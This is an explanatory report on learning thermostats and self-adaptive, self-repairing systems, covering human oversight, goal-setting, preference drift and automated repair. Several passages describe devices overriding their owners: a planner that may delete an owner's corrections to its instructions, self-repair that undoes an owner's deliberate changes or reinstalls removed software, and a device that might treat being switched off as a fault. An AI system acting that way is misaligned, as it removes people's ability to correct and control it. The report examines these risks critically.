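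The shared knowledge carries information from one pass to the next. It contains the current configuration, the goals, the list of options, the latest plan and the models the software uses for its estimates. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes it as a set of models that the managing system maintains while it runs. A person who can edit this knowledge can change what the device does next.

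The table below applies the same steps to a learning heating controller. It lists options a designer could offer the household, more than most owners would want to use.

| Step | A person could set | A person could see | A person could approve or veto | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Which sensors run, and how often | The readings | Use of the motion sensor in a bedroom | None after the choice |
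| Analyse | How large a change in habits or gas use triggers a new timetable | The trigger and a shortlist of timetables | The need for any change | Small, though a high trigger makes the controller react later |
| Plan | Goals, limits and their order of priority | The chosen timetable and the runner-up | The new timetable | However long the person takes to answer |
| Execute | Hours in which no change may start | Each change as it happens | Continuation of the change, by stopping or undoing it | None, but the house may already be cold |
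| Knowledge | How long the controller keeps its records | The habits it has learned | Use of a misleading fortnight, by deleting it | None at once, but the controller has to relearn |

Options become harder for a person to see as devices grow. In *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces*, Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues (2022) worked with a 37-node version of DeltaIoT that has 4,096 configurations. They trained a neural network to predict which configurations were likely to meet the goals, so that the software analysed only those. This had a negligible effect on how well DeltaIoT met its goals. But the neural network removes most of the options before a person sees any shortlist, and it may remove one that the person would have preferred for a reason nobody had entered.

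Someone on the loop may also see the right data without understanding what it means for other people. Most supervision tools raise technical alarms, such as a warning that a drone is flying too close to the ground. *Runtime Advocates* (2025) proposes adding software personas that each point out current risks from one group's perspective. In a home, one persona might warn that a planned night setting is too cold for a visiting grandmother.

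### Approvals that expire

Approving each plan seems to give a person the most control, but only if they can answer quickly. The DeltaIoT software took 37 seconds on average to find and apply new settings. The person would have about seven minutes to approve each plan before the plan missed its slot, and could receive 76 requests in 12 hours.

A delayed answer can also be wrong by the time it takes effect, even if it was right when the person gave it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated systems, including DeltaIoT. A checking program approved actions that kept the system within a set limit. They then tested the same actions against the system's state eight steps later. In DeltaIoT, 24% of the approvals that had been correct were no longer valid. The lowest figure was 3.4%, in a system that distributes computing jobs. If each step lasted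 as long as a cycle of the real Leuven network, eight steps would take 76 minutes, and a person could easily leave a phone notification unanswered for that long.

Answering faster might not help much. In the simulated DeltaIoT, about 48% of all verdicts, both approvals and refusals, had flipped after one step, and that share hardly changed afterward. In other systems, verdicts flipped more gradually. In a simulated online marketplace that repairs its own faults, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

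Shraga and colleagues suggest giving each approval an expiry date, which they estimate roughly as

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit ÷ average recent change per step

Suppose packet loss is 7%, the limit is 10% and the loss has recently changed by about half a percentage point per step. The approval then lasts 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 steps. If the change would take effect only at step eight, the software discards the approval and uses a safe alternative. This rule cut expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8% across the five systems. In DeltaIoT, it removed them all without lowering the network's average performance score, whereas a fixed deadline for every approval lowered the score considerably.

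The researchers compared performance scores only in DeltaIoT, and the formula fails when conditions change suddenly. They also used programs rather than people as approvers, although they argue that the problem affects any approver who takes time to answer. The argument is convincing for a household. An owner who agrees at eight in the morning to turn the heating off because everyone is out has not agreed to leave it off at noon if a child has come home ill.

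A device can avoid the wait by asking for decisions early and reusing them. In *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems* (2024), a user of a simulated 25-node DeltaIoT network chose the corrective action each time a problem arose during a learning phase, and the software learned from those choices. Packet loss was slightly higher than with the network's original rules. That increase seems worth accepting to let a person decide how the network responds, as long as later problems resemble the ones the person saw.

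### From actions to goals

People mostly control self-adapting devices by setting goals and limits, because approving every action is slow and tiring. A boiler's owner, for example, defines a good result instead of deciding when the boiler fires. A single goal or limit can govern thousands of later actions, including some the owner would never have thought of, so its exact wording matters a great deal.

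Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues distinguish three types of goal. A threshold goal is to keep a quantity above or below a limit, such as never letting a bedroom fall below 16 degrees. A set-point goal is to keep it close to a chosen value, such as within half a degree of 20. An optimisation goal is to make it as small or as large as possible, such as getting the lowest gas bill. Their software applies the thresholds and set-points first, then optimises among the remaining options.

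The same wish can lead to different outcomes depending on the form it takes. In a simplified example, Weyns and colleagues use all three forms to express a wish for low latency, meaning little delay in delivering packets. A threshold of 6.5% leaves many configurations to choose from. A set-point of 6%, with a margin of 0.2 points, leaves two. Minimising latency leaves one, so energy and other concerns can't affect the choice.

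People can also rank their goals. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) gives the example of DeltaIoT users who put low packet loss ahead of low energy use. A ranking is easy to state, but software that applied it strictly would drain the batteries to save a few packets. People who say that comfort matters more than cost rarely mean that any gain in comfort is worth any price.

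DeltaIoT also shows that software can miss an improvement with only small trade-offs if nobody sets a goal for it. At first, Weyns and Iftikhar gave the software no goal for latency. It met the limit on packet loss and kept energy use low, but packets were delayed by an average of 18.6% of a cycle. The researchers then added a third goal, to keep average latency below 5%. Over the next 12 hours, the delay became too small to measure, while packet loss rose from 5.78% to 7.10%, still within its limit, and energy use rose by about 2%.

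A goal can also be too loose. DeltaIoT's limit on packet loss applies to the average over 12 hours. If the network lost 4% of its packets in each of eleven hours and 70% in the twelfth, the average would be 9.5% (assuming equal traffic each hour), and the software would have met its goal even though it lost most of the data in the last hour. Similarly, a bedroom could average 18 degrees over a day and still be dangerously cold at four in the morning.

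Formal proof does not solve this problem. Before installing the software, Weyns and Iftikhar used a program called a model checker to prove, for example, that the loop cannot get stuck and that it eventually carries out every step it plans. They note that these guarantees hold for the models, and that the choice of configuration is only as good as the models behind it. For the tracking condition, proof can therefore show that a device follows its stated goals, but it can't show that those goals include all the reasons that matter to the household. Even with a complete list of goals, a device can still learn behaviour that users don't want.

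An engineer had to add the latency goal by expressing it in code, building a model to estimate latency, updating the loop and verifying it again. The update program then waited until no adaptation was under way, paused the loop, loaded the new version and carried over the stored data. The network kept running throughout. A family could not have done this to its heating controller, because people can control a device through goals only if they can write those goals in a form that the software accepts.

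### Language models as planners

Language models could lower that barrier, because they accept goals in ordinary words. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the planning step to a language model. The model's instructions state the goals and limits in plain English, and it can look up past events and simulate an action before proposing it. A separate program rejects any plan that breaks a fixed limit, such as a maximum of three servers. Simple rules handle emergencies, because the language model takes about 7.5 seconds to reach a decision. That delay would be slow for a car's brakes but hardly noticeable in a heating system.

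The researchers tested the system on a simulated website that can add servers or drop optional content when traffic is heavy. Their figures don't fully support their claim that it consistently beat older methods. With GPT-5 as the planner, it scored 5,445 points, about 1% more than the best older method, which scored 5,378. With two of Google's Gemini models, it scored less than that method, at 5,294 and 5,093. The GPT-5 version also answered 6.2% of requests late, compared with 3.3% for the best older method. In a second test, which involved switching between image-recognition programs, the system responded faster and switched far less often than the competing method, but its results had lower confidence. The experiment shows that a language model can roughly match planners that specialists build from detailed mathematical models. Newer language models may well do better.

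Part of the system's success came from a second language model that periodically reviews past decisions and adjusts the thresholds and wording in the planner's instructions. In one illustration, emergencies tend to follow when the servers are 80% busy, so the model lowers the planner's danger level from 90% to 80%. When Pandey and colleagues switched this component off in a Gemini version of the system, the score fell from 5,294 to 3,904 and late answers rose from 6% to 18%.

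An owner could read a planner's instructions and correct them with a sentence, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. But if the device can also edit those instructions, it may later delete the owner's correction or add an instruction that changes its effect. A sensible design would keep the owner's instructions separate from those the software writes, and let only the owner change them. The program that enforces fixed limits already works somewhat like this, because the reviewing model adjusts the planner and its thresholds but leaves the limits as the designers set them.

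### Learning preferences, explaining changes and working with users

Language models could also help people who share control with a device. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, looked for evidence of this in research published up to June 2024. They found 5,874 papers and kept 219 as relevant. Only three of the 5,874 came from conferences on self-adaptive systems, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as robotics and programming. The language models in these studies are also more than two years old, and current models probably have lower error rates.

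Of the work on learning preferences, the most useful result for a household comes from a system that plans work shared by people and robots. A language model converted remarks such as "I have back pain today" into penalties for particular tasks, so that the planner would give the heavy lifting to the robot. A heating controller could treat "I'm at home with a cold until Friday" the same way. Other researchers used language models to write personas, short profiles of typical users. In a study with 11 participants, these were virtually indistinguishable from personas written by people. The profiles are therefore plausible, but such a profile can still be wrong about a particular family. Li and colleagues also found a lack of research on conflicting preferences, such as cost against efficiency, where a heating controller most needs guidance.

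An owner who reads a clear explanation of why the heating changed may trust it more than it deserves. In one study, language models searched computer logs for signs of trouble and explained what they found. Six experts, each with more than ten years' experience, rated the explanations an average of 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. Yet the models were poor at finding the trouble, with an F1 score of 0.412. (The F1 score combines how many alarms are correct with how many problems the system catches, and 1 is perfect.) In another experiment, with 32 participants, language models helped people complete programming tasks more effectively than web searches did. This is better evidence because it measured what people could do with the explanations instead of how much they liked them. Li and colleagues add that explanations of code mostly describe what a program contains and describe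 little of how it behaves when it runs, which is what the owner of a changing device needs to know.

Research on systems that work with their users mainly concerns robots and games. One system infers what its human teammates intend from their actions and plans around them. Another decides when a robot should help and when it should stay quiet to avoid disturbing people. A third lets users inspect and correct the intermediate steps of a language model's work. A household could use this approach to change only the Sunday mornings in a timetable it otherwise accepts. Li and colleagues call all this work preliminary and warn that a human correction might cause faults in a self-adaptive system. They also note that earlier studies of people on the loop usually assumed trained operators. Ordinary users know less about the device, and much less research examines how it should adjust to them.

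### Negotiating ethics while the device runs

Even a device that understood each person perfectly would have to decide what to do when people disagreed. Designers usually settle such questions in advance with fixed rules or a single ethical theory. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that this can't work for long, because people's ethical preferences differ, depend on the situation and change over time. They propose that devices negotiate these preferences while operating, within limits fixed by law.

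The proposal relies on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers what law, regulation and safety rules require, which is not negotiable. Soft ethics covers the remaining choices, where several answers may be defensible. The researchers' example is a drone that monitors the environment. Airspace rules are hard limits. Within those limits, flying more often would give better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of nearby residents. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, the place and the mood of the community.

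Such a drone would treat ethical preferences as requirements that it keeps updating. It would gather them from the people affected, detect conflicts, negotiate a compromise within legal limits and record the reasons for it. Designers would specify how the device collects preferences, who takes part and how it handles disagreement, rather than the compromise itself. Their control, which had already moved from actions to goals, would move again to the procedure that sets the goals.

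Nobody has built this system. Autili and colleagues say they offer no concrete solution, and they list research questions they plan to pursue through prototypes, simulations and user studies. Existing negotiation software is mostly used to bargain over prices and resources, where both sides can express what they want in numbers. Privacy and the peace of nesting birds have no common unit, the same difficulty Kozlovski raised about tracking.

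The researchers acknowledge several other obstacles. Negotiations may never reach agreement, or may take too long for the device to act in time. Some affected people can't take part, such as a baby in a home or a neighbour who doesn't know about the drone. People might also manipulate the process by giving the device misleading signals about what they want. For example, a teenager who complained about the cold every hour might get more heat than a grandparent who said nothing.

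The case for negotiation is strongest where a device, like the drone, affects many people who can't easily meet to agree. It is weaker in a home, where a family can talk and enter what they decide as a goal. A heating controller could alert two people that they keep changing the same setting in opposite directions, and leave the negotiating to them.

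## Can a device drift from what its users want while working as designed?

Yes. A device drifts when its behaviour gradually moves away from what its users would choose, and this can happen without any fault. The device may optimise something that only roughly represents what people want, or count their silence as agreement. People may also adjust to the device, which then learns from the changed behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from learning thermostats in ordinary homes.

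### Learning from the dial

The Nest, which went on sale in late 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had one, ten of which also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest's software has changed since, but they found a general problem. The thermostat built its schedule from the temperature changes people made, using those changes as a proxy for their preferences.

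One man said in February 2012 that his Nest thermostat seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was staying with him and disliked the heat, and the thermostat had added the change to its daily schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told researchers. The thermostat had worked as designed, but it recorded only that he had turned the dial, not why.

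More sensors might not reveal why people turn the temperature up. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which describes a simulator of energy use in buildings, cites a case study of 20 occupants. For seven of them, the times when they turned the temperature up matched no environmental variable.

The dial also reflects some of a person's aims better than others. Many participants had bought the Nest to save energy, but they mostly adjusted it when they felt too hot or too cold, so it learned about comfort. Its motion sensor was also a poor guide to whether anyone was home. After about two hours without movement nearby, the thermostat treated the house as empty. One man working at home noticed he was getting hot and found the temperature at about 27°C. In four of the ten diary households, the thermostat made the opposite error and wasted energy because it failed to detect that everyone had left.

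### Silence as consent

Suppose a woman likes her bedroom at 18°C at night. To save gas, her heating controller lowers the night temperature by 0.2°C a week and treats the lack of a complaint as permission to continue. She complains only when the room is more than 1°C below her preference. When she does, the controller returns to the last temperature she didn't complain about and stays there.

| Week | Night temperature | Gap from her preference | Entry in the controller's records |
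|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8°C | 0.2°C | No objection |
| 3 | 17.4°C | 0.6°C | No objection |
| 5 | 17.0°C | 1.0°C | No objection |
| 6, first night | 16.8°C | 1.2°C | Objection |
| Rest of week 6, to week 26 | 17.0°C | 1.0°C | No objection |

The temperature settles at 17°C. For 22 weeks of the 26-week heating season, the user sleeps in a room at least a degree colder than she would choose. The records contain only one objection in 182 nights, so she appears satisfied 99.5% of the time.

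The small steps matter. A single cut of 1.2°C would have drawn an objection on the first night, and the controller would have gone back to 18°C. In general, the final gap is

gap = size of one step × number of whole steps that fit within her tolerance

which here is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0°C.

A neighbour who prefers 17°C and objects to anything colder would produce the same records. The controller therefore behaves identically for two people who want different things, which fails the tracking condition. The first woman would probably also say nothing at 19°C. Her silence shows only that she can tolerate the temperature, and the controller picks the cheapest temperature she will tolerate.

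If she instead turned the dial back to 18°C herself and the controller started again, the average would be 17.5°C, and she would have to object every six weeks. Asking her once a season whether she would like the room warmer would reveal more about what temperature she wants than her lack of complaints does.

Google sells a milder version of this. According to Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings*, the service lowers some winter temperatures by a fraction of a degree a day, typically about 1°C in total. It looks for reductions at night first, when owners "may never even notice". Unlike the imaginary controller, it asks for consent at the start, marks the temperatures it has changed and stops after a limited period. It also makes smaller cuts if someone turns the heating up. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Market Transformation Study of Thermostat Optimization Services* found that ecobee and Resideo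 offered similar opt-in services in 2020.

Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017), an independent evaluation of the Google service, covered 6,716 thermostats whose owners had opted in for the winter. Heating ran for 4.75% less time, and fewer than 5% of participants dropped out. But more than half of the participants who answered a survey had noticed temperature changes, and a third of those said their homes had become less comfortable. That is at least one respondent in six, several times the share who dropped out. Many of them overrode some or all of the changes, but most of the discomfort didn't show up in the drop-out rate.

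People who evaluate devices can make the same mistake as the devices by inferring what users want from indirect evidence. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Evaluation Report* included no customer feedback on a later set of services, and its evaluators instead estimated comfort from opt-out rates and the earlier pilot's surveys.

### When people adapt to the device

The example assumes that the woman's preference stays at 18°C, but people get used to things. In a white paper on Seasonal Savings, Nest said that changing the settings over several weeks allowed "people to adjust". Suppose her preference falls by 0.1°C for every week of cuts. She then doesn't object until week 11, when the controller reaches 15.8°C. After that one complaint, it settles at 16°C, two degrees below what she would have chosen in the autumn.

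Whether this is a loss is debatable. If she has come to like a cooler room, she saves money and gives up nothing. But she may just have stopped noticing the cold. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) describe a woman with a manual thermostat who forgot to raise the temperature from about 18 to 21°C when she came home. She realised only after her husband remarked on the cold two days in a row.

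People also change their behaviour to manage the device. One of Yang and Newman's participants erased a chaotic timetable and then limited himself to three temperature changes a day, to give the thermostat less to learn. Another walked past his thermostat every hour for six hours so that it would detect him. A learning device treats such behaviour as ordinary evidence of what people want. If owners make fewer corrections because the device overreacts, it gets fewer signs that anything is wrong. Google still encourages owners to manage their own behaviour in this way. Its *Improve energy savings with your Nest thermostat* says that the thermostat "will never stop learning" and that owners should teach it good habits.

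Yang and colleagues returned to nine of the original households after 12 to 21 months. Many people had not looked at their thermostats' timetables for six months or more. When the researchers asked them to check, members of four households were surprised by what they found. One couple's thermostat had been cooling the house at weekends while they were away. In another home, a woman believed the thermostat sensed when the family was in and what temperature they liked, but one of the couple's two thermostats had no timetable. The researchers think the participants might never have found these problems without the interviews. Nine households are too few to show how common this is. The early buyers were also mostly affluent and technically skilled, so less confident owners might have fared worse.

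### Sensible devices that clash

Two devices can also produce behaviour that neither would produce alone. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts at noon on weekdays, once everyone has left. The heating controller's motion sensor detects the movement, and after a fortnight the controller warms the house every day at noon. Both devices are doing what their makers intended, and neither maker could have found the problem by testing its own product. Ten devices form 45 pairs that could clash, and twenty form 190.

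Services that control the same thermostat have already come into conflict. In the Resideo evaluation, a service that the utility Portland General Electric used to reduce demand at certain times conflicted with one that optimised heating schedules, and made the scheduling service less beneficial. Google had to decide which of its own energy-saving services would take priority. Its Nest Renew adjustments replace those from Seasonal Savings after the first season, but during that season a household may be offered both.

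A single company can rank its own services, but a vacuum cleaner and a heating controller from different makers have no such ranking. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019) lists "uncontrolled cooperation among things" as an ethical concern. Loke notes that a device is worth more if it can cooperate with many others, so makers have a reason to connect devices even though each connection could cause more surprises.

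### Values for the process of change

The Delft philosopher van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues against letting devices judge their own changes morally, even when designers can't foresee how the devices will develop. He distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences: designers may be careless, they may lack knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome may depend on events and choices that haven't happened yet. Building good values into a product mainly addresses carelessness. Systems that adapt by themselves are more prone than most to the other two causes, and may gradually stop serving the values their designers built in.

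Van de Poel has two objections to machines with moral reasoning. One is that engineers are far from being able to build them, partly because nobody fully understands what human moral ability consists of. This objection is probably weaker now that language models can discuss everyday moral conflicts fluently. His other objection is that a machine that reasoned well about morality would still not know the future, and adding the reasoning would make the system more complex, which tends to produce more surprises. For example, a heating controller that could reason about morality might still mistake a vacuum cleaner for a person. This second objection doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

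Instead, he proposes "meta-values", which govern how a system may change rather than what it should do at any moment. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. Designers would build them in as hard constraints that the system's learning could not alter. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm, though they are important, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may change. In his view, designers should handle those values in the ordinary design of each system.

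For a heating controller, reversibility could mean always offering the owner a way to undo changes. Transparency would mean explaining both why the boiler is on tonight and how the controller's behaviour came to change. A message such as "nights are now 1°C cooler than in October, because nobody objected" would reveal the drift in the example. The two values depend on each other, since an owner who doesn't know about a change has no reason to reverse it.

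Van de Poel also wants systems to stay open to human intervention, including uses their designers did not plan, so that people can respond to surprises and set priorities that differ from the designers'. He accepts that this openness also allows misuse and that restricting users is sometimes better, for example with a chainsaw that runs only when the user holds down two controls. A home heating controller seems a better candidate for openness, except for its safety limits.

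His proposal aims to keep drift correctable. It doesn't prevent drift, and he doesn't claim that it does. Reversing a change to the system also doesn't reverse its consequences. For example, an owner can restore the settings from October, but that won't undo how expectations have changed since then.

### Why drift can be hard to undo

Kuilman's doctoral thesis at Delft, *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), is largely about this difficulty. It starts from David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but hard to change by the time people know its effects. Kuilman calls this process entrenchment and argues that it reinforces itself, because people build habits, rules and further technologies around an invention, and each addition makes the invention harder to remove.

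The technology also changes people's standards for judging it. Kuilman compares this with the "extinction of experience" in environmental research, where people who spend less time in nature may become less willing to support protecting it, and then have even less contact with it. Over time they may become unable to imagine an alternative. A child who grows up in a house where software sets every temperature might never consider that a family could choose the night temperature.

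Kuilman thinks AI makes this worse because it spreads within months, and because systems that learn from existing data favour what already exists. A record of what people did becomes a rule for what happens next. He suggests three remedies:

- **Interoperability.** Open standards would let people replace a product without losing everything connected to it, as they can switch email providers and still write to the same people.
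- **Limited scale.** A cap on the number of users would contain the damage if a technology turned out badly.
- **Responsibility for influence.** Designers would answer for the ways their products change how people see and act, perhaps for a fixed period.

Interoperability looks like the most practical option for household devices, but it could transfer the drift to a new device. If the woman moved her learned timetable to a rival's controller, her bedroom would still be at 17°C. Kuilman acknowledges that a cap on users could hide problems that appear only at large scale. His argument is philosophical and concerns whole societies, so it doesn't establish how strongly a single household device changes what people want.

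### The case for adaptation

Fixed settings can also drift from what users want, because they stay the same while the household changes. Kuilman makes a similar point about AI systems, which fit their purpose less well as the world changes. The fair comparison is therefore with how people actually use ordinary controls, which is often badly. Yang and colleagues also studied 16 people with manual or programmable thermostats. Some never used the timetable function, and one regularly waited up to two hours for his house to cool because he had not bothered to learn it. A woman who later bought a Nest had worn a sweatshirt indoors in summer because her old thermostat was too confusing to adjust.

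Larger and newer studies confirm that people keep wanting something other than what they programmed. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues randomly assigned 1,385 Californian households either to receive a programmable smart thermostat that did not learn or to keep their old one. Over 18 months, the new thermostats had no statistically significant effect on energy use. Households overrode their own settings nearly 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), the average occupant of 1,401 single-person households made 0.9 manual changes a day. Remote control does not fully solve the problem. In a study by Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013), ten people who had it for three months controlled their heating with 78.8% accuracy.

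A device that learns from users' corrections could well follow their reasons better than a timetable they wrote once and forgot. In Yang and Newman's study, nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours, said the Nest had learned their settings well enough, while eight said it had not. Frequent overrides show that fixed timetables fit badly, but if many of them respond to a guest, a fever or a late night, a device that treats each one as a lasting preference will also fit badly.

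Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag exceptions, so that the device applies a change without learning from it. The man with the pregnant daughter could have marked the cooler setting as temporary. Yang and Newman warn that people can't always tell at the time whether a change is an exception, and that it is unclear when a device should ask them to review it. A heating controller could wait until the guest has left and the old pattern has returned, and ask before making the change permanent.

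## Does self-repair preserve what the owner wants?

Self-repair preserves what the owner wants only if the reference state includes it. Often the reference state records what the maker considered normal, or how the device happened to be set when it last worked. Because the device treats any difference from that record as damage, whoever writes the record decides what gets repaired, and the device may undo the owner's own changes.

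Repair can mean restoring a saved state, writing a patch or replacing a physical part. When a heating controller restores last month's program and settings, the result is predictable because the device has been in that state before, but the controller loses whatever it has learned since. A patch, which is new code meant to remove the fault, can leave later changes alone, but it creates a program that nobody has run before. A replacement part can change what the device can physically do. Household devices that repair themselves mostly restart or restore a saved state, but language models already write patches for ordinary software.

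### When the owner's change looks like a fault

Suppose a woman tapes over the motion sensor in her bedroom because she doesn't want a record of when she gets up at night. Her heating controller receives the same signal a broken sensor would send. It restarts the sensor, gets no better reading and uses her phone's location instead. An engineer would consider this a successful repair, but it has undone her decision. The DeltaIoT software could also undo a technician's decision, since it treats any setting it did not apply as a reason to look for new settings.

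Some laptops have reinstalled software that their owners had removed. In 2015, owners of certain Lenovo models found that the company's programs came back after they wiped the disk and installed a clean copy of Windows. At each start, the laptop's firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system, checked whether one Windows system file was Lenovo's version and replaced it if it was not. Lenovo's version then installed other Lenovo software. After a researcher reported security weaknesses in the feature, Lenovo issued new firmware without it.

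The security company Absolute uses much the same mechanism to track stolen laptops. If a thief wipes the disk, the firmware reinstalls the tracking program. A business that paid for this service would call that a repair because it chose the reference state. The Lenovo owners had no such choice, so they had good reason to call theirs an intrusion.

Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2024), researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, divide this choice between the owner and the maker in *Self-Healing by design*. They recommend that the owner set the limits beyond which a system counts as unhealthy, because those limits reflect how much risk the owner accepts. The maker declares which conditions are secure, such as the device's condition out of the box. The software then returns to a declared condition at regular intervals, even if no one has found a fault.

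This division is reasonable for security, since few owners could judge whether a program is safe. But a secure state may not be the one the owner wants. A new heating controller, for example, is secure but has no information about the family. The maker can also change the reference state, because a restart can load a patched version instead of the original.

In Finner and colleagues' demonstration, a program for steering a vehicle, a countdown appears before the main component restarts. The user can start the restart at once or postpone it, but not indefinitely. Finner and colleagues also warn that restarting is much easier for programs that store nothing between tasks than for programs that do. A learning heating controller does store information, and most of its value lies in what it has stored about the household.

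A maker could restore the program and keep the stored settings. That protects the family's timetable, but it fails if the settings are faulty, for example because a damaged memory chip has scrambled them. A repair that replaces more removes more unknown faults but also erases more of the owner's choices. A sensible compromise would be to keep a separate list of the owner's deliberate changes, such as the taped sensor, and to ask before reversing any of them.

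### Restarting from a clean copy

In *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues at TNO (2026) tested how well repeated restarts work against intruders. The software they studied protects web applications in data centres and builds on Kubernetes, a common platform that runs programs in sealed packages called containers. By default, Kubernetes checks every 15 seconds that each program responds, and it restarts the container if the program doesn't.

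TNO's software places a small companion program next to each application to intercept these checks. The companion's one rule is to withhold the reply if monitoring tools have reported both a break-in and that harmful code has run. Kubernetes then treats the application as failed and starts a clean copy. Nobody has to work out what the intruder did, because the restart wipes everything held in memory or temporary files.

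The team ran each of two attack scenarios ten times, with two attacks per run. The software detected every attack, and every restart removed the harmful code. For the first attack in each run, detection took 3.2 seconds on average in one scenario and 3.8 in the other, and restarting took a little over nine seconds in both.

These results are good but narrow. The researchers used handwritten attack scripts on a deliberately vulnerable application made for security training. They did not test an attacker that uses AI to adjust its methods, or the intended arrangement of four copies, in which three keep working while the fourth restarts. They used a mathematical model to find that at least three of the four could stay healthy on average. In that model, the software had to scan every 3 seconds against the fastest attacks, but every 18 seconds was enough in a slower scenario.

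The experiments also revealed two unexpected problems. After detecting one step of an attack, the companion ignored repeats of that step for 60 seconds, a delay meant to stop it overreacting. After five restarts, Kubernetes began to postpone further ones because of its own safeguard against endless restarting. Researchers working on an industrial controller had run into the same limit. Gijsen and colleagues doubt that one setting can suit every case, because repairing too readily interrupts service while holding back leaves real faults in place.

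A clean copy also contains the weakness that let the intruder in. Gijsen and colleagues point out that attack and repair could alternate indefinitely, until something changes the application itself. The same applies to ordinary faults. If a heating controller crashes whenever the clocks change, restoring last month's program fixes it only until the next clock change.

Based on their experience, the researchers advise that a human supervisor be in control at all times. The supervisor should be able to switch the software instantly to a mode in which it only monitors and records, freeze or undo its changes, and reset it to an approved configuration. The study did not test whether supervisors would use these powers well, but the same powers would suit a household device, provided that the device doesn't treat being switched off as a fault to repair.

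### The gap in checking repairs

Removing the underlying weakness usually takes a patch, and researchers have put more effort into producing patches than into checking them. *AI-driven self-healing across the edge–cloud continuum* (Bonilla, Diaz-de-Arcaya and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI that repairs distributed computer systems, drawing on 99 peer-reviewed studies published since 2021, selected from 2,930 records. The field has moved from watching for faults to acting on them, and language models write complex patches well. But the studies often lack rigorous tests of whether a repair breaks something else or opens a security hole, especially in live systems whose behaviour varies from moment to moment.

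It is also hard to tell whether a repair has restored correct behaviour or only hidden the fault. For example, a controller that ignores a bedroom sensor reading 45 degrees stops raising an alarm and reports only normal-looking values, but the bedroom may still be cold. *The Troubleshooter That Never Sleeps* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI agents that would handle such faults in connected devices and refer only ambiguous cases to people. In its example, the agents cut off a faulty traffic sensor and use an estimate from neighbouring sensors instead. The researchers have not tested this design. It includes checks after each repair, but a check that looks only for plausible numbers could approve a wrong estimate.

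Bonilla and colleagues add that current methods can't handle many real failures because whether something is an error depends on the context or on an organisation's goals. Many errors in a home are like this. For example, heating an empty house is usually a fault, but it is correct on the day a family comes back from holiday. To address this, some of the studies require a person to approve any repair above a set level of risk.

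The review covers data centres and the networks connected to them, so it offers little direct evidence about household products. It also excludes company reports and other work that was not peer reviewed. Makers may test repairs more thoroughly than the published research suggests, but outsiders can't easily check.

### Repairing what isn't broken

A repair program can do harm by finding faults that don't exist. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured how often this happens when a language model repairs the same program repeatedly. They used 20 programming competition problems, with 40 human solutions to each, some correct and some not. The model looked for bugs, changed the code and then repeated this on the changed code. It saw no test results or history of its earlier changes. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was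 correct.

The repair rate is the chance that an incorrect program becomes correct in one round, and the damage rate is the chance that a correct program becomes incorrect. In one setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs, made a single edit per round and always chose its most likely output. Its repair rate was 0.062 and its damage rate was 0.293. Since every program was correct at the start, the repair rate here measures how often the model fixed programs it had broken.

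A simple model with two states, correct and incorrect, shows where such rates lead. If *p* is the share of correct programs, then after one more round

new share = *p* × (1 − 0.293) + (1 − *p*) × 0.062

The share stops changing when the model damages as many programs as it repairs, which means that *p* × 0.293 = (1 − *p*) × 0.062. Solving for *p* gives

long-run share = 0.062 ÷ (0.062 + 0.293) ≈ 17%

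If all the programs start out correct, 71% are still correct after one round, 52% after two and 27% after five. The table applies the same formula to this model's other results when it always chose its most likely output.

| What the model could change | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit per round | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
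| One edit per round | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| The whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| The whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

Repeated repair works best when the programs are broken and the model can rewrite all of the code. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model allowed only one edit may be changing a correct solution toward the one it would have written, and breaking it in the process.

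The long-run shares are rough because the formula assumes that every program has the same chance of repair or damage in every round. In the table, those rates vary with the starting condition. The formula also treats changes as random, but a model that always picks its most likely output gives the same answer to the same code, so each program eventually stops changing or enters a loop. In one loop, the model removed a "+ 1" from a calculation and put it back in the next round, with a confident reason each time. Some loops alternate forever between a correct and an incorrect program. A device that kept a record of its own changes could detect such a loop and stop.

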